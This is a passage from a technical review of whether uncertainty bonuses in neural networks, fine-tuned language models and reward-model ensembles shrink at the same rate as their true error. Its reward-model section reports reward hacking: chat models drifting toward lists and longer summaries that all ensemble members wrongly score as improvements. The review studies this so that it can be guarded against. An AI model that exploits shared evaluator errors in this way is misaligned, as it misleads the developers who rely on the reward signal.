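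Rosso and colleagues trained the same small vision transformer for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with a gradually falling learning rate and for 1,000 epochs with a fixed one, and the uncertainties developed differently under the two schedules. In ResNets, a dropout rate of 0.5 gave clearer power laws than lower rates. In their one test on a fine-tuned language model, the uncertainty stayed flat across all data sizes.

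The fall in uncertainty may also come partly from the networks' predictions becoming more confident. In a two-class problem, a network computes a score and converts it into a probability π. Rosso and colleagues note that the variance of π is approximately [π(1 − π)]² times the variance of the score. If more data moves a typical prediction from 0.90 to 0.99, the first factor falls from 0.0081 to 0.000098, so the variance of π falls about 80-fold even if the variance of the score stays the same. This may help explain why dropout uncertainty falls with data in these experiments, although Osband and colleagues proved that the spread from a fixed dropout rate does not shrink when every example is repeated.

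The smaller bonus is appropriate if the network's increased confidence is justified, because its probability can then be off by less, but if the network is overconfident, the bonus shrinks while the error remains.

### Power laws for the true error

To measure the error, researchers need the true probability of each label. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, get it by generating their own images. For each class, they train a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into an image by reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, they can compute the exact probability of any image under each flow. They then use Bayes' rule to get the probability of each class given the image, and from that a classifier's excess error on the image.

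The researchers generated images with flows trained on AFHQ, which has animal faces in three classes (cat, dog and wild animal), and on ImageNet-64, which has 1,000 classes. They trained five kinds of classifier on 100 to 10,000 of these images, or up to 45,000 for ImageNet-64, with three seeds. The excess error fell roughly as N^(−α), where N is the number of training images. The table gives the fitted values of α.

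| Network | AFHQ | ImageNet-64 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.039 ± 0.007 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| ViT-Base | 0.032 ± 0.010 | 0.018 ± 0.004 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.030 ± 0.008 | 0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Swin | 0.030 ± 0.005 | 0.027 ± 0.010 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.135 ± 0.025 | no steady fall |

These exponents are far smaller than 1, the exponent for regular models. With α = 0.039, a hundred times as much data lowers the excess error by only 16 percent. The square root of the excess error, which a bonus should follow, falls by about 9 percent.

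In the same work, the excess error of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on AFHQ fell from 0.160 nats at 100 images to 0.026 at 40,000, an average exponent of about 0.30. The vision transformer's excess error fell from 0.131 to 0.117 over the same range, an exponent of about 0.02. Khorasani and colleagues do not explain why ResNet-18 improved so much faster than ResNet-50, and the reason is not obvious.

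There are other reasons to be cautious about the sizes of these exponents. On AFHQ, the researchers soften the flows' class probabilities with a "smoothing temperature" of 500, so the reference partly depends on a setting they chose. In a separate comparison of label types, the ordinary label is an image's most likely class, with no random variation. If the networks in the scaling experiment trained on such labels, more data would push them towards certainty instead of the softened probabilities, and some of the gap would never close. In the label comparison, networks trained directly on the probabilities were more accurate than those trained on ordinary labels at four of five dataset sizes, by up to about one percentage point.

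Khorasani and colleagues emphasise that excess error keeps falling after the total loss appears to level off, because label noise dominates the total. This is a good reason to measure the two separately. But for ResNet-18 on AFHQ, label noise contributes only 0.012 nats, less than half the excess error remaining at 40,000 images.

On ImageNet-64, the excess error was nearly flat between about 2,000 and 10,000 training images (two to ten for each of the 1,000 classes), then started to fall again. The researchers suggest that the networks were reorganising their internal representations. A bonus proportional to 1/√N would shrink 2.2-fold over this plateau while the error barely changed.

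MobileNetV3's excess error even rose in this range before it fell. The researchers say this is because the network is overconfident when trained on little data, which makes its excess error artificially low. But they measure excess error against the true probabilities, so overconfidence should increase it.

### Comparing the two slopes

Neither of these studies fits both exponents on the same models. Rosso and colleagues measure uncertainty without a known truth to compare it with, and Khorasani and colleagues measure the error of single networks without estimating their uncertainty. Comparing exponents across the two studies would mean little because their datasets, networks and training methods differ.

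The exponent of the error also varies. The fall in excess error that Paplhám and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen labels corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8, while the exponent in the flow experiments is between 0.003 and 0.3. A bonus with a fixed exponent, even the classical 1/√N bonus, cannot match all of these. A 1/√N bonus scaled to fit ResNet-18's error on AFHQ at 100 images would be about eight times too small at 40,000, because the bonus falls 20-fold over that range and the square root of the excess error falls only 2.5-fold.

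*Calibrated and uncertain?* comes closer to a direct comparison because it measures error and uncertainty on the same models. The researchers generated points in a plane from two overlapping classes, so they knew the true class probability everywhere. They trained six methods on between 250 and 10,000 points. They trained each neural-network method 20 times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability, which is already in the units of a bonus.

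As the training data grew, all six methods' predictions moved towards the true probabilities. On test points from the training distribution, the average uncertainty fell or stayed constant for five of them and rose for the sixth, evidential deep learning. The researchers fitted no exponents, and the error measures were noisy and did not always rank the methods in the same order. The experiment therefore shows whether each method's uncertainty rises or falls with more data, but not whether it shrinks at the same rate as the error.

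### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities and uses its spread as the epistemic uncertainty, so there is no need to train an ensemble. With two classes, the distribution over the probability of one class might be centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* why this spread does not shrink as the training data grows.

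For most of these methods, the training loss is the average prediction loss plus λ times a penalty for moving away from a flat prior. The researchers prove that the best output under this loss is a fixed Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over class probabilities. Its parameter for each class is 1 + p/λ, where p is the true probability of that class. This formula does not include the number of training examples.

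A Bayesian would hold a Dirichlet distribution of this form after seeing 1/λ labels at the input in the true proportions. With λ = 0.01, the network's uncertainty is what 100 labels would justify, however many it has seen. The table shows this for a class with a true probability of 0.7, assuming the network reaches its target.

| Labels at the input | Typical error of the observed share | Evidential bonus, λ = 0.01 |
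|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.045 |

In a proper Bayesian calculation, the prior counts once and every label counts once, so the prior's weight relative to the average loss falls as one over the number of labels. The evidential loss keeps that weight fixed at λ. Lowering λ as the data grows would help at a single repeated input, but inputs differ in how much relevant data they have, and the same λ applies to all of them.

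Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training evidential classifiers on increasingly large samples of a real dataset. Test accuracy rose, while the average epistemic uncertainty on held-out data stayed almost constant. The estimate of label noise also changed with λ, although label noise is a property of the data.

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, however, the evidential uncertainty rose with data, as did the evidential bonus in Jiménez and colleagues' regression experiment. The theorem describes the best possible output and doesn't predict a rise. The rise may occur because a network with little data fits its few labels too confidently, so its spread starts below the target and grows toward it as data is added.

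Evidential networks can still rank inputs well. When Paplhám and colleagues compared how well fourteen methods order CIFAR-10 images by excess error under log loss, an evidential network came first. The target distribution is widest where the true class probabilities are most even, so its spread follows label noise, which is strongly correlated with excess error on those images. That can't be the whole explanation, because NatPN has the same kind of loss and came last, though it also scales its output by an estimate of how common the input is.

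Shen and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values always made the networks better at detecting unfamiliar images. They conclude that evidential networks are useful as detectors, but that the size of their uncertainty has no statistical meaning. To fix this, they train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network was best or nearly best at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong predictions, and they report that its epistemic uncertainty behaves properly. It takes more computation to train because the ensemble must be trained first.

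### Too little uncertainty when data is scarce

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. From about 1,000 images upwards, the ensembles' uncertainty on test images, measured by mutual information, fell as the training set grew. Below 1,000 images it rose with more data, even though an ensemble's uncertainty should be highest when it has seen the least data.

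The ranking by uncertainty also failed with small training sets, where the images that the ensemble misclassified had almost the same epistemic uncertainty as the ones it got right. With large training sets, the misclassified images had clearly higher uncertainty. An active-learning system that starts from a few hundred labels would therefore get little guidance from the ensemble early on, when it has the most to learn.

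To see how the effect depends on network size, Fellaji and Pennerath trained simple networks with two hidden layers at many combinations of layer width and training-set size, using both ensembles of ten and dropout. On the MNIST digits, more data reduced uncertainty at every width, as expected. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was highest along a diagonal ridge from small networks with little data to large networks with a lot of data. Large networks with little data had low uncertainty, which is the "hole" of the title. They were no less accurate than smaller networks, so checking accuracy would not reveal the problem.

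Fellaji and Pennerath also tested whether the uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. It did worse than chance in the hole and in small networks trained on a lot of data, where the house numbers got less uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 images. They do not explain either result. Part of the pattern may come from the training schedule. They trained the simple networks for a fixed number of epochs, so a network with 500 images took a hundredth as many training steps as one with 50,000.

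### Collapse in larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests an explanation for the effect of network size. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of many networks, the members agree with one another because averaging removes most of their differences. To demonstrate this, Kirsch grouped 24 small WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 into 24 ensembles of one network, 12 ensembles of two, and so on up to two ensembles of 12, and measured the disagreement between the groups. On images of house numbers, the disagreement shrank steadily as the groups grew, and the ability to tell these images from CIFAR-10 images declined slowly.

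Kirsch hypothesized that a single wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so the members of an ensemble of wide networks disagree less. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST and increased their width up to 128-fold. Mutual information fell as width increased, both on the familiar digits and on unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. The table compares digits with clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The second column gives the difference in average mutual information between the two, and the third gives the probability that a clothing image has higher mutual information than a digit.

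| Width | Difference in mutual information | Detection of clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 4× | 0.169 | 0.840 |
| 8× | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 32× | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| 128× | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The difference nearly halved, but detection improved slightly. The collapse therefore reduced the size of the uncertainty without harming the ranking. A bonus multiplier tuned on a small network will thus be too small for a larger one trained on the same data. People often enlarge the model as they collect more data, which shrinks the bonus for a second reason, unrelated to what the model has learned from the data.

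Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide MNIST network by choosing different subsets of its weights. Their disagreement was nearly as large as that of ten separately trained networks. He notes that this is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A similar extraction from large pretrained image classifiers gave mixed results.

He also cites the theory that infinitely wide networks learn the same function from every starting point. That holds only if the random function a network computes before training doesn't affect the result. In the infinitely wide ensembles that Zanger and colleagues analyse, it does affect the result, and the members still disagree away from the training data.

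Uncertainty commonly collapses as models grow, but Rosso and colleagues found exceptions. In ResNets with 12 million to 60 million weights, uncertainty from dropout hardly changed with size, while uncertainty from a variational method rose. In vision transformers with dropout, uncertainty fell, but with exponents smaller than 0.2, so a tenfold larger model would have at most 37 percent less uncertainty.

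### Almost no uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the deep classifiers in *Calibrated and uncertain?* showed almost no uncertainty on test points far from the training data, whatever the training size. These points lay roughly 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units from the centre of the data, while nearly all the training points lay within about 30 units of it. Apart from one noisy result, the network ensembles and the dropout network gave their predicted class a probability close to 1.

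The networks' ReLU units can cause ensemble disagreement to vanish far from the data. Once an input is far enough away, each network's output becomes a linear function of the input. The score then keeps growing in magnitude with distance, so the probability approaches 0 or 1 and every member of the ensemble becomes certain. If they are all certain of the same class, they no longer disagree.

In the outer part of one test set, the networks' confident predictions almost exactly matched the true probabilities, so a tiny bonus was justified. On the other dataset, their predictions in the outer part were first too low and then too high.

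In another test, the researchers gave both classes the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the ensembles and the dropout networks gave probabilities that depended heavily on direction and training settings. The evidential network could be set up to correctly predict 0.5, but its uncertainty was still close to zero.

Two methods that don't use neural networks did better on the main datasets. A Gaussian process gave distant points a probability of about 0.5 and high uncertainty. That uncertainty fell as the training set grew, even though the new data contained no information about those regions, because the method re-estimates the overall scale of the function from the data. When both classes had the same distribution, the estimated scale went to zero, and so did the uncertainty everywhere. A Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates how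 common each kind of input is, also gave distant points high uncertainty. On one of the main datasets, that uncertainty increased with more data, which the researchers suspect is a numerical error.

They also varied network size, learning rate and regularization strength. The networks that showed more uncertainty far from the data had usually learned the task badly. Replacing the ReLU units with tanh units, whose output is bounded, sometimes raised the uncertainty there without reducing accuracy, but not consistently across datasets or training-set sizes.

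## Fine-tuned language models

A network that starts from random weights learns everything from its training set, so the size of that set roughly indicates how much it still has to learn. A fine-tuned language model is first pretrained on a huge amount of general text, then trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of one task. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, but the usual uncertainty methods count only the fine-tuning examples.

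The resulting bonus can be too large or too small. If the model already learned the task in pretraining, its error is small from the start, and a bonus based on a few hundred examples is too large. If the model learned a systematic error in pretraining that the fine-tuning data doesn't correct, every copy in an ensemble makes the same error, so the copies don't disagree about it and the bonus is too small.

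### Uncertainty over the fine-tuned weights

Many users fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds a correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, 0.4 percent of the matrix's 16.8 million.

The Laplace approximation estimates a distribution over a network's weights from one trained copy. Yang and colleagues applied it to LoRA in 2024, and *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their steps. After fine-tuning, they take the trained LoRA weights as the mean of a normal distribution and compute its covariance from the curvature of the training objective. A weight gets a small variance if changing it slightly would make the fit much worse. The full curvature matrix would have 4.3 billion entries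 even for the single correction above, so they approximate it with smaller factors.

Rosso and colleagues work out how this uncertainty should shrink if a linear approximation replaces the network. For two classes, the variance of the network's score at an input is

j'(Σ wᵢjᵢjᵢ' + λI)⁻¹j.

Here j is the gradient of the score at that input with respect to the adjustable weights, jᵢ is the gradient at training example i, and λ is the strength of the prior. The factor wᵢ equals πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), where πᵢ is the model's predicted probability for example i. Apart from this factor, the formula is the square of the elliptical bonus, with gradients as features. The sum includes only the fine-tuning examples. Pretraining affects the result indirectly, through the gradients and the predicted probabilities.

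### Why Phi-2's uncertainty stayed flat

Rosso and colleagues used the Laplace method to estimate uncertainty in Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. They fine-tuned it on subsets of increasing size from two datasets, one of Quora question pairs and one of school science questions. The estimated uncertainty stayed flat as the subsets grew. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that the fine-tuning sets are so small compared with the pretraining data that they barely change the model's uncertainty.

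Rosso and colleagues' own check on small networks counts against the alternative, that the method is generally unable to register the effect of more data. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on 5 to 500 points from a two-class problem and computed the full curvature matrix. The curvature grew in proportion to the number of points, N, and the variance approached the 1/N trend for every prior strength they tried, from 0.001 to 1. However, this check does not cover the factored approximation that makes the method computationally feasible for a language model.

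The saturation explanation also needs an extra step, because the formula leaves out pretraining examples. Except in the last row, the table applies the formula to a model with one adjustable weight and a gradient of 1 at every input. The bonus is the square root of the variance.

| Case | Bonus, 100 examples | Bonus, 400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prior (λ = 1), unsure model (π = 0.5) | 0.196 | 0.100 |
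| Strong prior (λ = 10,000), unsure model | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Weak prior, confident model (π = 0.9999) | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| Weak prior, weight that the training data never affects | 1 | 1 |

The confident model best fits the saturation explanation. If pretraining has made the model almost certain of its answers, each new example adds almost no curvature. Converting the score into a probability then shrinks the bonus about 10,000-fold, so the reported uncertainty is close to zero at both training-set sizes.

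In all three flat cases, the prior sets the size of the bonus and the fine-tuning data hardly matters. Showing that the model has nothing left to learn would require a flat error curve as well as a flat bonus curve, and Rosso and colleagues do not report Phi-2's test error. Repeating the experiment with a much weaker prior would help distinguish the last case from the others, because the bonus should then start to fall in every case except the last.

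### Error and confidence at two training sizes

Some later work reports both accuracy and calibration for fine-tuned models. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives results for several methods on Llama3.1-8B, including C-LoRA, which makes the uncertainty over the LoRA weights depend on the input. One task, WinoGrande, is to choose which of two words completes a sentence. It has a small training set and a medium one about four times as large.

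These figures also give an estimate of the error rate implied by the model's confidence. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian-LoRA* that language models tend to guess even when unsure, and that fine-tuning on small datasets makes this worse. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error. The last column below is 100 minus that sum.

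| Fine-tuning data and test | Calibration error (%) | Actual error rate (%) | Error rate implied by confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 16.8 | 22.7 | 5.9 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 10.0 | 18.4 | 8.4 |
| OpenBookQA science questions | 6.5 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| The same model on chemistry questions | 26.5 | 54.4 | 27.9 |
| The same model on physics questions | 30.3 | 59.6 | 29.3 |

On WinoGrande, more training data lowered the model's error rate but raised the error rate implied by its confidence, so the model was most overconfident with the least data. Fellaji and Pennerath saw a similar pattern in image ensembles trained on fewer than 1,000 images. On unfamiliar subjects, the implied and actual error rates both rose more than fourfold, but the implied rate stayed at about half the actual one.

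This evidence about rate is weak because it covers only two training sizes, and the calibration errors vary by one or two points between runs. Confidence also reflects both label noise and lack of knowledge, so it is not strictly an uncertainty bonus. The results depend on the base model and settings. In *C-LoRA* (2025), a version without random sampling had a calibration error of only 7.2 percent on the small WinoGrande set, using LLaMA2-7B. None of these experiments fits slopes to both the epistemic uncertainty and the error of the same fine-tuned model.

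### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score each response. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in scores, so a response that scores 1 point higher has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the chat model to write high-scoring responses, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chat model can exploit errors in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. To guard against this, a developer could subtract an uncertainty bonus from the score, most obviously the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models.

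Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that using that uncertainty to choose which examples to label did no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They also penalised large total scores for each pair of responses, because preference data fixes only the difference between the two scores. Without the penalty, the models could disagree by an arbitrary constant.

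On held-out preference data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing among 16 new responses, models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Each model's top choices scored higher with models from the same pretraining run than with models from other runs, which suggests that models from the same run shared some errors.

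Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also worked better than ensembles that shared one pretraining run. On a summarization task, the largest models' top picks beat the original chat model's responses 90 percent of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3 percent with a shared pretraining run, and 85.3 percent with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so the percentages may be too high.

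Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. After training on helpfulness scores, the language model wrote about half of its responses as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All ensemble members scored these changes as improvements, so their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the responses far from the preference data, into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong way.

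### What later work found about shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose each of J members has an error made up of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Disagreement among the members does not include the variance they share. The table shows four members whose shared and individual variances both start at 0.5, under the assumption that four times as much preference data cuts the individual variance to a quarter and leaves the shared variance unchanged.

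| Relative amount of data | Bonus from disagreement | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The uncertainty bonus falls as 1/√n, but the prediction error barely changes. The two could fall together if the new preference data also corrected the errors that the ensemble members share.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no statistic of the members' scores can reveal the error that all members share. If every member overrates lists by half a point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were half a point better, so detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality.

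In their measurements, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This figure is uncertain because they used another learned model as the reference for quality, and noise in the reference cannot be distinguished from an error the reward models share. Their two reference models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On 120 maths test problems, a rule that subtracted an uncertainty penalty did not reliably pick better answers than the plain average. The model writing the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

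Errors that models share matter less when they cancel. *Wrong Together* (2026) used several language models to simulate how users would respond. An invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time for differences between estimates, but only about 71% of the time for absolute levels, where chance is 50%. If all the models overstate two quantities by 10 points, the difference between the quantities is still right. This is encouraging for reward models, which need only the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. However, a shared preference for lists does not cancel when only one of the responses is a list.

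Ensembles can use less compute by sharing more of the network. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the members are separate output layers on one network, with 20,480 trainable weights in total. Their predictions still differed on which responses were better and by how much. But members like these all use the same internal features, so the differences between their predictions can't reflect anything those features leave out.

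*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a related result for models that predict the next state of a physical scene from frozen pretrained features. For one-step predictions on familiar scenes, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error. The correlation weakened over longer predictions, although disagreement kept growing. The number of steps predicted ahead ranked errors as accurately as disagreement did.

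### Counting responses during preference training

Other researchers add a bonus to make a chat model try new kinds of responses. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* presents COPO, which alternates between writing responses, ranking them and retraining the chat model. The paper proves a regret bound for an elliptical bonus, assuming that the true reward is linear in known features. The bonus in that proof includes a factor of 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B limits the length of the reward's weight vector. The factor grows from about 5 at B = 1 to about 150 at B = 5, because people's choices carry little information when one response is far better than the other.

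The practical version replaces the elliptical bonus with 1/√(N + λ), where N is a pseudo-count for the prompt and response together. A small coin-flip network, trained to predict random labels, estimates N from the language model's final internal state. A tuned weight replaces the theoretical multiplier.

The researchers ran three rounds of training on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares responses to simple instructions, Zephyr's best length-adjusted win rate was 27.2 percent with the bonus, against 22.2 percent for the same training without it. Llama's was 35.5 percent with the bonus and 33.2 percent without it. Zephyr's responses also became longer in the last round, and the researchers suspect that the bonus treated longer text as novel.

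The COPO researchers checked the bonus only against benchmark scores. They plotted its average over the three rounds, but the responses changed from round to round, so the plot doesn't show how the bonus shrinks for a given response. A check against error would have been fairly easy, because a separate model ranked all the responses. The researchers could have treated its rankings as the truth and tested whether the chat model's implied preferences were most often wrong where the bonus was large.

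### A bonus that avoids estimating uncertainty

Some earlier bonuses train the reward model to raise the highest value that any chat model could reach after subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Li, Oh and Li (2025) analyse the theoretical form of these bonuses in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They show that with the standard Kullback–Leibler penalty, training with the bonus gives exactly the same chat models as training without it, because the reward model can raise this value by adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, which changes no preference. With several other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the reference model already writes often.

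The replacement bonus depends on the chat model's probabilities. In its simplest form, it penalises the probability of each response in proportion to how often the reference model writes it. A response with a reference probability of 0.2 is pushed down 20 times as hard as one with a probability of 0.01. This favours rare responses, but it does not estimate how wrong the reward model is. A response can be rare because it is nonsense, which the reward model may already score correctly.

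Li and colleagues judged the bonus by final scores and by the novelty of the responses. With the standard penalty, models trained with its three versions won 79.7 to 81.0 percent of comparisons with the original Mistral model, while the model trained without a bonus won 78.4 percent. The gains were larger on maths problems whose correct answers the reference model rarely found. On AIME 2025, a competition exam, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 23 percent without the bonus to 28 or 29 percent with it.

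They did not compare the bonus with reward error. The size of the bonus would not have been informative anyway, because the best weights for the three versions in the maths experiment ranged from 0.000005 to 50.

### Learned counts for reasoning search

Some systems search through many partial solutions before they answer. Standard tree search picks each branch by the UCB rule, whose bonus depends on visit counts. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* points out that this treats two wordings of the same idea as separate options, each with its own large bonus. Its method, LPC-MCTS, uses a coin-flip layer on the language model's internal states to give similar branches similar counts.

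The researchers prove that if every poor idea has m equivalent wordings, counting each wording separately leads to m times as much cumulative regret in the long run as sharing one count among them. In the proof, each wording still keeps its own average reward. If the search has tried one wording once and the whole group 100 times, that wording's bonus is ten times smaller than its single observation justifies. The smaller bonus is harmless in the proof because the best option is alone in its group. If the learned counts grouped a good idea with similar-looking poor ones, the search could stop trying it too early.

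With learned counts in both training and testing, average accuracy on five maths competitions rose from 27.8 to 32.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.1 to 66.5 percent for Qwen3-4B. The gains were smaller on questions that require looking up documents. The researchers freeze the coin-flip layer at test time, so visits during a test search do not change a branch's learned count. The bonus reflects how familiar an idea was during training, while the error in the branch's estimated value depends on how often the current search has tried that branch.

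The LPC-MCTS researchers tested the counts more directly than the COPO researchers did. Branches with similar counts tended to have similar meanings, with modest correlations of 0.25 to 0.36. Training the layer on one branch raised the counts of branches with the same reasoning by 5.5 percent and lowered the counts of branches with different reasoning by 3.2 percent. These tests show that the counts carry over between related ideas but do not measure the error in a branch's estimated value. On problems with known answers, the researchers could measure that error by completing each branch many more times and comparing the average result with the search's estimate.
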